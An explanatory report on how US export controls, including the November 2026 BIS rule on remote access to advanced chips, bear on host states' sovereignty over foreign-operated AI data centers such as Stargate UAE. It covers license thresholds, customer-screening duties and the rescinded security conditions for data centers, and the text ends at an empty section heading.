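# Host-state sovereignty over foreign-operated AI data centers under US security conditions

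## What is a foreign-operated AI data center, and who controls what inside it?

A foreign-operated AI data center is a facility in one country whose computers are run by a company from another. Countries in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and elsewhere host such sites, many of which depend on chips that American companies design. The United States controls who may receive those chips through export licenses, which are government permissions to ship, re-export or transfer a controlled item. It can attach conditions to a license, such as a duty to report on the chips or to keep certain customers from using them. The country where the data center is located is the host state, and the country whose law controls the export of the chips, here the United States, is the supplier state.

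One site therefore operates under two governments' rules. The US expanded its rules in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers export controls, issued a rule covering data centers worldwide. The rule requires a license when a data center supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026).

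### What the building contains

A data center is, at its simplest, a concrete warehouse full of computer servers, according to an AFP article that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025. The servers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets of a standard width, and a large site runs tens of thousands of servers at once. One company may fill the whole building, or several clients may share it. Fast network equipment connects the servers, and a great deal of other machinery supplies power and removes heat. The power and cooling equipment stands out most to a visitor, according to Axios's *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026).

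An AI data center differs from an ordinary one mainly in its chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel, and the most powerful fall under US export controls on advanced computing. These chips use so much electricity that the industry states the size of a site in watts. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, divides an AI data center's power use into nested layers: the GPUs; the servers, which also contain ordinary processors and storage; all the computing equipment, including network switches; and the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. "IT power" covers the computing equipment but not the cooling.

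The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 servers draws about 140 kilowatts, Reuters reported in May 2025. At that rate, 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi can run about 1,400 servers, or roughly 100,000 chips.

"Compute" is the amount of calculation that chips can perform. Because one chip may do several times the work of another, analysts measure compute in a common unit, often the output of Nvidia's older H100 chip, rather than by counting chips. US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS adds up across many chips to judge a whole data center.

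### Why governments guard the chips and the model weights

The same servers can run a bank's chatbot or help a foreign army with its research, so the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Since 2023 it has also restricted sales to Gulf states, out of concern that the chips would reach China, as The Star reported in *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*.

Companies can get around the restrictions by moving the hardware or by renting it. A company that rents buys time on chips in another company's data center, sends its work over the network and collects the results, so no chip crosses a border. Lawyers and officials call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes its legal status before the November rule as unsettled. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent this workaround through data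 centers in third countries.

Analysts disagree about how much each route matters. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, thought chips were unlikely to leave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for China, because American companies or firms closely linked to them would run most of the machines. They worried more about customers who might rent the chips to build harmful models, and they called for strict know-your-customer checks, in which an operator finds out who its customers are and who owns them. The article is broadly enthusiastic about the Gulf deals and appeared the week they were announced, before anyone had worked out the details of the checks.

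The weights of AI models trained on the chips are also worth guarding. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who copies them has the model. Patel and colleagues point out that training can cost billions of dollars in chip time, data and salaries, while the finished weights take up only a few terabytes. They could fit on a few portable drives. In January 2025 BIS placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, those trained with 10^26 or more calculations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time. BIS rescinded the rule containing those controls in November 2026.

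Chips and model weights need different protection. An inspector can detect a stolen server by counting the hardware, but a count will not reveal that someone has copied the weights, because copying leaves the originals in place.

### Who holds which role at Stargate UAE

A company that runs its own data center on its own land is landlord, chip owner, operator and user at once. International projects usually split these roles. In colocation, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own computers. In other cases, the tenant rents computing power without owning any of the computers.

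Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi by OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and several partners, divides roles between two countries. It is a 1-gigawatt part of a larger campus that the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled in May 2025. The campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now does, according to Zanon in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). OpenAI promised Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts for 2026 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

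| Role | What the holder controls | Holder at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power, cooling, doors | G42 (UAE), through its developer Khazna |
| Chip owner | Sale, lease or removal of the servers | Probably G42; unconfirmed |
| Operator | Daily running of the computers | OpenAI and Oracle (US) |
| Tenant | The work that the chips do | OpenAI (US) |
| Chip supplier | Delivery of the chips, under US license | Nvidia (US) |

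*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the launch announcement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, identifies the builder and the operators and lists the American network company Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. G42 is an Emirati AI company with state backing. OODA Loop, summarizing a press report, wrote that G42 pays for the buildings and that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The landlord is thus very close to the host government, whereas a private landlord elsewhere may have quite different interests from its own trade ministry.

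The ownership of the chips is the least certain entry. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page updated on November 18, 2026, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user, and adds that reported export agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. However, The Star's October 2025 article, which came from Bloomberg, reported that the first Nvidia licenses under the US–UAE agreement included no chips for G42. It also reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country. Both accounts can be right, because the American plan at the time set aside a fifth of up to 500,000 chips a year for G42. That is up to 100,000 chips, about as many as the first 200 megawatts would hold. The United States has since eased its restrictions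 on the UAE, and *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, September 2026) reported that G42 was among the companies that could now buy advanced chips without asking Washington each time. G42's ownership is therefore more plausible than it was in 2025, but still unconfirmed.

OpenAI appears twice in the table because it both helps run the computers and uses them. A tenant that operates the machines decides who logs in, what software the machines run and what records they keep, whereas one that only rents space depends on its landlord's staff for many things.

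As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. It expected the first two buildings to reach 200 megawatts in December, and Khazna told Bloomberg that it would deliver that amount in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI based its estimate on how long similar buildings took, because its newest satellite image dates from November 2025. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts for the campus in 2026, but OpenAI, Khazna and Epoch AI all give 200.

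The plan for the site may change. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a September Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some possibly underground, after Iranian attacks on the region and an Iranian video that named Stargate as a target. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Fattah and colleagues also reported that the first phase of the campus apparently no longer used the Stargate name.

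### What sovereignty means here

Territorial sovereignty gives a state the authority to make law for the people, property and events on its territory, including any data center, and the exclusive right to enforce law there. Only its own police, inspectors and courts may search a building, seize a server or arrest a manager, unless it agrees to let another state's officials do so.

A state's right to enforce law on its territory is much more exclusive than its authority to make law. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it, but that states have considerable freedom to apply their own laws to people and acts abroad. Lawyers still dispute how far that freedom goes.

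In Abu Dhabi, Emirati law governs the building site, the power supply and the staff, while American law can bind Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI because they are American companies. An American official needs the UAE's consent to enter the site and count the servers.

The UAE has given that kind of consent before. Its embassy describes a US customs facility in Abu Dhabi where American officers inspect travelers before departure and enforce US law, and presents it as evidence of trust between the two countries. Legally, the arrangement is an exercise of Emirati sovereignty because the UAE chose to allow it. A host's consent to oversight of AI chips would have the same legal form. But a host that later withdrew consent might receive no more chips, and a data center needs new ones every few years to stay competitive.

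Companies and officials also use the word "sovereign" more loosely. OpenAI wrote that its national partnerships would help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", where "sovereign" means roughly that a country has its own AI services and computing power. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, said in November 2026 that data centers must be secured "as sovereign assets", and that this protection must cover every vendor with remote access to their systems, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was speaking of data centers in general, but at a foreign-operated site the vendor with the most access may be the operator itself.

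### Owning a site, regulating it and seeing what runs on it

A host government can own or regulate a data center and still not know what its chips are doing. At Stargate UAE, ownership also does not bring a free choice of customers. G42 pays for the buildings, but the Commerce Department's announcement reserves the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (large cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers", and commits both governments to work together on customer checks.

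A host government may know little about who uses the data centers on its territory. Malaysia has full authority to make law for the many data centers it hosts, but in November 2026 its trade ministry did not have details from operators about their customers in China, The Straits Times reported in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government had never required operators to disclose this, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, added that colocation operators may also have "limited visibility" of who ultimately uses the machines. They can measure a tenant's electricity use and know who enters the building, but the tenant owns the computers. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would give the ministry more information, but only on chips that fall under US export controls.

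The supplier state can also gain visibility into how a data center is used. G42 is testing a system it calls the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE embassy says gives "US partners" a real-time view of American chips in the UAE and uses cryptography to track every workload on them. The embassy is promoting the partnership, and the system is still a pilot. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, said only that it "could" give American policymakers full transparency. If it worked as the embassy describes, American officials could learn more about how some computers in Abu Dhabi are used than Malaysia's trade ministry now knows about computers in Malaysia.

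The central question about these data centers is what a host state gives up when another state sets the rules for machines on its territory. Foreign inspectors in the building would be the most visible loss of control, but a host can lose some control without them. Under the November rule, for example, a Malaysian data center may need American permission to sell a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, even where Malaysian law allows the sale.

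## How can a US license reach into a building in another country?

American officials cannot enter a data center in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi and cut off one of its customers, but they can block the site's next shipment of chips and punish an American company that ships them without permission. BIS relies on this control over supply to set rules for how foreign companies use chips they have already bought.

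### How the rules follow a chip

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology that are "subject to" them. American-made goods are subject to the EAR wherever they are. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so BIS reaches those chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. The rule applies worldwide for advanced computing chips, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

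Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the EAR. American parts normally fall outside the EAR when they make up a small enough share of a foreign product. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a company cannot rely on this exemption for advanced chips if it knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

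Not every shipment subject to the EAR needs a license, but BIS can require one for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change in an item's user or use within a single foreign country. The in-country transfer gives BIS much of its reach into foreign buildings, because the owner of a server in Bangkok can make a "transfer" by putting it to a different use without moving it from its rack.

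These events may need a license depending on where the chips are going, who will receive them and what they will be used for. Under a destination-based rule, certain chips need a license to enter a listed country, whoever buys them. Under a headquarters-based rule, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license even if a company headquartered in Singapore does not. An end-use rule applies to a particular activity, such as running a supercomputer, in any country the rule covers.

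BIS can attach conditions to a license that bind the recipient after delivery. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of certain chips to China and Macau requires the final recipient to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. Licenses can also set security standards for the site itself.

### From chips for China to computing power anywhere

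The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, aimed at China, on October 7, 2022, and widened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam among the countries the 2023 rule added to the license requirement. BIS promised to approve most applications for the added countries and deny most for China. It also required a license for chips going anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

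The 2023 list left out Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. All four soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export lawyers in the National Law Review. Data centers there could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies that could not buy them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* suggests that smugglers also took some of the chips into China.

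In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a license for advanced chips going to any country, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explained at the time, and then eased the requirement according to how far Washington trusted the destination. Commentators called the resulting groups tiers:

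- The United States and a short list of close allies could obtain chips with few limits.
- Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, faced national caps on the number of chips, with ways for approved data centers to obtain more.
- China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out.

The system also regulated where companies put their computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up conditions under which approved cloud companies from the most trusted countries could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those countries. An approved company had to give BIS 60 days' notice before it moved chips from one country to another.

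BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, but it took eighteen months to do so. In the meantime, companies did not know which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe this uncertainty as the background to guidance that BIS published on May 31, 2026.

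The guidance confirmed that chips for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent still needed a license in every country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS's reasoning that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not suspend the requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they had "until further notice". Chinese companies could still rent capacity abroad, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that they did so, including in Southeast Asia.

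### The worldwide control on remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to the renting of advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale reads that unusual credit as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

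The central provision, a new end-use control, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips or servers to certain data centers. A company needs the license if it knows the items are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten counts 24 countries on the list, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case.

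The control applies to data centers everywhere outside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have not left the country, so the rule's wording does not cover a Chinese company that rents them.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832, and 758 H100s exceed the threshold. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 servers also exceed it, and they are a tiny fraction of what the first phase of Stargate UAE could hold.

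BIS says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. Frontier training takes far more than 758 H100s. That many chips would need more than four years, running nonstop at peak speed, to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The 758-chip threshold therefore covers many rentals that are much too small for frontier training, though a Chinese company could combine several rentals from unconnected sites. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of computing power a year without a license, more than twice as much as 758 H100s provide.

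#### Who counts as a customer

BIS considers who owns a data center's customer and whom that customer serves. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A customer with no Chinese owner can also trigger the control if it trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Thai startup that rents 1,000 H100s and provides its model to a firm in Shenzhen could therefore bring the data center's operator under the control.

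Before it ships, the supplier must obtain the results of the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS included indirect control so that companies could not avoid the rule through spin-offs or restructuring. Holland & Knight thinks this wording stretches the idea of an "ultimate parent" from ownership to control, which would cover more companies and be harder to check.

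#### When a site will not share information

Under the EAR, an exporter's awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge. The November rule also has BIS presume that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

BIS does not have to order a foreign data center to disclose anything, because the duty to obtain the information falls on the supplier. The supplier risks US penalties if it ships without this information, so it will demand it from the operator. In Malaysia, for example, most operators had promised their customers confidentiality. An operator may still be free under Malaysian law to keep that promise, but its supplier then has a strong reason to stop selling to it.

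The National Law Review notes that BIS can also act without any presumption, by telling a company that specified items need a license because of the risk of a prohibited use.

#### When the use changes after delivery

A data center may buy its chips to serve local banks and universities, then sign a large Chinese customer two years later. BIS counts that change as an in-country transfer, so whoever possesses the chips then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that ship without a license must warn their customers of this duty, so an operator in a host country should receive notice of the US rule with the hardware.

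Data centers that already provided large amounts of computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. After that, a site without a license will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

The control has an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online stores and social networks, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. It is unclear how this exception fits with the deadline, because Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that would also require operators serving such systems to have a license after 90 days.

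### What the threshold means for a particular site

If a customer with a Chinese parent company rents H100 chips from a data center outside the United States, the site must check the rental against both the new threshold and a 2023 control. BIS now reads the 2023 control to cover chips that a company exports on behalf of a Chinese firm, including when that firm remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's total computing power.

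| What the customer rents | Computing power | New control (over 12 million TPP) | Older control (over half the site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips at a site with 4,000 | 15.8 million TPP | License needed | Not triggered (25%) |
| 500 chips at each of two linked sites with 2,000 each | 15.8 million TPP in total | License needed | Not triggered (25%) |
| 600 chips at a site with 1,000 | 9.5 million TPP | Not triggered | License needed (60%) |
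| 600 chips at a site with 1,300 | 9.5 million TPP | Not triggered | Not triggered (46%) |

Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites does not keep the customer below the threshold if the sites are linked. BIS treats data centers as linked when they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough. Without such a link, each site would provide 7.9 million TPP and stay below the threshold. The definition does not depend on national borders, so linked sites in Malaysia and Singapore could count together, and neither government would see the whole rental from its own territory. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

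The older control depends on the customer's share of the site, so the same 600-chip rental needs a license in a small data center but not in a slightly larger one. A large campus could rent several hundred chips to a Chinese company without coming near half its capacity, but it would cross the new threshold at 758 chips.

Lawyers disagree about whether to add together the computing power supplied to several Chinese customers at one site. If two unrelated companies each rent 400 chips, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale describes the threshold in terms of the access that all covered companies receive, which would make it a combined total, and BIS's summary also refers to data centers that supply "companies". Katten describes it as an amount provided to "a" restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group separately. The plural in BIS's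 summary is weak evidence, and Morrison Foerster lists how to add up computing power as a key issue for public comments. Until BIS clarifies the point, an operator that counts only per customer risks breaking the rule.

If the threshold applies to total use, a data center in the host state with dozens of small Chinese customers needs a license once their combined use passes 758 H100s. If it applies to each customer separately, the data center could serve all of them without a license.

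### The five countries that need licenses for the chips themselves

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS says chips shipped to these countries have a higher than normal risk of being diverted to prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Katten, BIS will consider the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS when reviewing each application. A company's chance of getting chips in Malaysia may therefore depend partly on how the Malaysian government deals with Washington. Chips going to the UAE are subject to a separate license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

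Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license. Their suppliers must instead report the shipments to BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license and wait for a decision.

The American company loses its advantage when it rents to Chinese customers. As WilmerHale notes, the control on remote computing has no exception for sites that American companies operate. If the American company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese firm, it needs a license, as its Malaysian competitor would.

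### Why a foreign operator would comply

American courts and prosecutors can reach an American supplier that breaks the rules, but they may not be able to reach a foreign operator with no staff or assets in the United States. The host state has no general duty to enforce American export law. BIS can still make it difficult for the foreign operator to buy chips by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods, or by temporarily banning exports to it.

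The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies this pressure to governments, saying that it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists possible responses, including new license requirements for chips, lower status in the US export control system and restrictions on US imports from those countries. Import restrictions could affect exporters outside computing, such as those selling furniture or palm oil.

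A host state can legally refuse end-use checks, but local companies may lose supplies if it does. In an end-use check, American officials visit to confirm that an exported item is where the license says it should be and that its holder is using it as the license allows. In its first round of chip controls, the United States made clear that it may tighten restrictions on exports to companies whose government prevents these checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

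These penalties are most effective against companies that still need American chips to expand or replace their hardware. An operator that intends to run its existing chips until they wear out, or that can buy Chinese ones, has less reason to turn away a profitable customer.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

It is uncertain whether existing law lets BIS license remote computing. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Cloud companies relied on that advice for years.

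BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cloud computing, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. An agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, so BIS's support is suggestive but not conclusive.

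In BIS's favor, the November rule is written as a control on chips. A license applies when a company exports or transfers hardware for a particular use, and BIS has imposed similar end-use controls on supercomputers since 2022. This argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier sends chips to a data center and knows whom they will serve. It is weaker for chips installed years ago, because only the remote customer changes. The 90-day requirement is the most open to challenge, since a site that continues an existing contract has not obviously transferred anything. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition those licenses would lift.

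Lawyers also object to BIS's claim about what its 2023 control has always covered. The control applied to chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips, and that it already covered a Chinese firm renting more than half of a data center. BIS therefore urges companies that broke the control under this reading to report themselves.

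The National Law Review article objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and that in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services to China. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before making any disclosure. If BIS is right, a data center in Southeast Asia may have been breaking American law since 2023 by renting most of its chips to a Chinese company, even though its host government allowed the rental and BIS's published advice on cloud computing appeared to as well.

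## What do the security conditions require at the site?

The most detailed public account of the security measures the US government wants at foreign data centers comes from rules that no longer apply. In October 2024, BIS created a program that preapproved particular data centers to receive advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added a long list of security duties. BIS removed the program in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The conditions in current licenses are mostly secret, so the old list shows which duties BIS has considered useful, but not what any site in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh must do today.

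### The Validated End User program

Under the Data Center Validated End User program, BIS examined the data center in advance, and suppliers could then ship to it without applying for a license each time. The rule that created the program, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), covered every country to which advanced chip exports required a license, except those under arms embargoes. BIS expected only ten applications.

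An applicant had to describe its guards, its network, its rules on staff access and the computing power each use required. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented this. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments took part in the review. BIS then set out the conditions in an approval letter and could tailor them to the site's risks. A rejected applicant could still apply for ordinary licenses.

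In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned these themes into a standard list of 19 paragraphs. It also split the program into a "universal" approval, which companies from the United States and its closest allies could seek for sites in many countries, and a "national" approval, which covered a single country.

No company had to meet the program's most demanding paragraphs, which covered baseline security, AI-specific security and staff vetting. According to a notice from BIS (2025), companies had a full year to comply, which put the deadline in January 2026. By then BIS had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the paragraphs, so there is no record of what they would have cost or how well they would have worked.

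### Buildings, staff and equipment

Under the BIS baseline, a site had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that handle the most sensitive unclassified federal data. Each year, an outside assessor accredited by the office that runs FedRAMP had to attest that the site complied. A private firm, rather than officials of either government, would therefore have done the routine check.

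Server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Some construction requirements came from a Defense Department manual for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. The operator also had to install hardware and software to detect tampering with the chips.

Before the chips arrived, the operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipping plan that recorded who held them at every stage. The operator had to inspect and count the chips on delivery. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS. When the chips wore out, it had to dispose of them in a way that others could verify.

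The staff rules covered everyone with access to the building or its computer systems, which would include remote administrators. BIS did not require administrators to be American. It told operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, or for an organization on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies from those countries needed extra vetting. An engineer in Kuala Lumpur who once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, would have been ineligible for unescorted access whatever her nationality. Operators would have had fewer eligible people to hire in a host country with many Chinese employers.

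The operator also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on communications equipment that US regulators list as a security risk. It had to tell BIS about joint ventures with companies from the arms-embargoed countries, and about their loans to it and shares in it, apart from some very small stakes. American limits on investing in Chinese technology applied to the operator, its parent and its subsidiaries, even if none of them was American.

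### Customers, model weights and records

An approved operator had to check who its customers were and monitor what they did. It was responsible for ensuring that the chips did not serve the armed forces or intelligence services of the arms-embargoed countries, or support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses anywhere.

BIS also restricted the training of the most advanced unpublished models. An operator needed permission to train one outside the United States and its closest allies, or to rent computing power for such training to a company based outside those countries. It could adapt a finished model without permission if the extra training used no more than 25 percent as many operations as the original training. These limits did not apply to running a finished model for users.

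An operator that held the weights of such a model had to keep them on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed software interface.

This was strict. A thief could copy a two-terabyte set of weights in six months at roughly 127 kilobytes a second, or about one megabit per second, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Almost any connection fast enough for commercial use would therefore have needed the narrow interface.

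The operator had to log how customers used the system, keep its records for five years and give them to BIS on request. It also had to report to BIS twice a year. Under the October 2024 rule, these reports could include the chips in stock, when they arrived, how the site was using its computing power, and a list of customers with what each one did. The January 2025 list added a count of the chips at each facility, including any that the company had lost, moved or resold and any that had failed.

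The public duties in force since November 2026 are much narrower. They cover customers and shipments and set no standards for guards, staff or network security. The National Law Review explains that the chip supplier, not BIS, keeps the records of the operator's customer checks.

BIS requires monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five newly restricted countries, but law firms disagree about who must file them. Katten says the American recipients must, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must. The disagreement matters less when a cloud company ships servers to its own foreign site, because it is both sender and recipient.

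### Who does the work, and what Washington can see

The table covers the rescinded program and, under customer screening, the duty that chip suppliers have had since November 2026.

| Duty | Who carries it out | What US officials could see | Does it reach the host government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, building and network security | Operator, with a yearly outside assessment | Security plans and the assessor's attestation | No, apart from the rule on seizure |
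| Staff vetting | Operator | The vetting plan, and records during an audit | No |
| Exclusion of Chinese equipment and influence | Operator | Joint ventures, shareholders and lenders | If the state owns the operator |
| Customer screening | Operator; the chip supplier must now obtain the results | Customers, their owners and their use of the site | If a state body is a customer |
| Protection of model weights | Operator | Records during an audit | No |
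| Usage logs | Operator | Records on request | If a state body is a customer |
| Chip counts | Operator | Number, type and location of chips, and losses | No |
| On-site reviews | US officials, with the operator's cooperation | The site and its records | Yes, because officials need its consent |
| Government assurances | Host government | The host's promises and its export controls | Yes |

Most of the information would have come from the operator. US officials could have compared a chip count with the supplier's sales records, but they would have found it harder to check what the operator said about its customers' work without its logs or a visit.

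### Duties that reach the host government

Under the October 2024 rule, a company could get approval only if the host government gave the Commerce and State Departments assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. US officials would also consider the host's export controls and its support for international export control agreements. A company could therefore meet every technical standard and still be denied approval because of the host government's policies.

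BIS eased this demand in January 2025 for companies from the most trusted countries. Only those seeking national approval needed an arrangement between the two governments, so an American cloud company with universal approval could have equipped a site in a country that had made no commitments to the US government. However, if either government ended an existing arrangement, BIS could revoke the national approvals and stop universally approved companies from operating there, so a host that withdrew could have lost its American operators as well as its local ones.

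BIS asked the company to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, but only the host state can consent to them. In practice, the host government would have had to cover the reviews in its assurances or tolerate them.

BIS wanted every operator to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips," but it did not identify who might seize them. It could have meant armed thieves, or the host state's own police and courts. If the requirement covered the police and courts, an operator would have needed a plan for resisting the authorities whose law governed its building. BIS did not explain what such a plan could lawfully contain.

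The conditions could also affect the host state as a customer or an owner. If an interior ministry had rented computing power for unlawful surveillance, the operator would have been in breach. If the state owned the operator, the limits on investment in Chinese technology could have extended to a state holding company, because BIS applied them to parent entities. The host also could not have the chips moved to a local company it preferred, because an approved operator needed American permission to transfer them to anyone else in the country.

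If BIS later stopped requiring a license for a type of chip in that country, all these duties ended for those chips, but the operator remained liable for earlier violations.

### What is public about Microsoft, G42 and the current licenses

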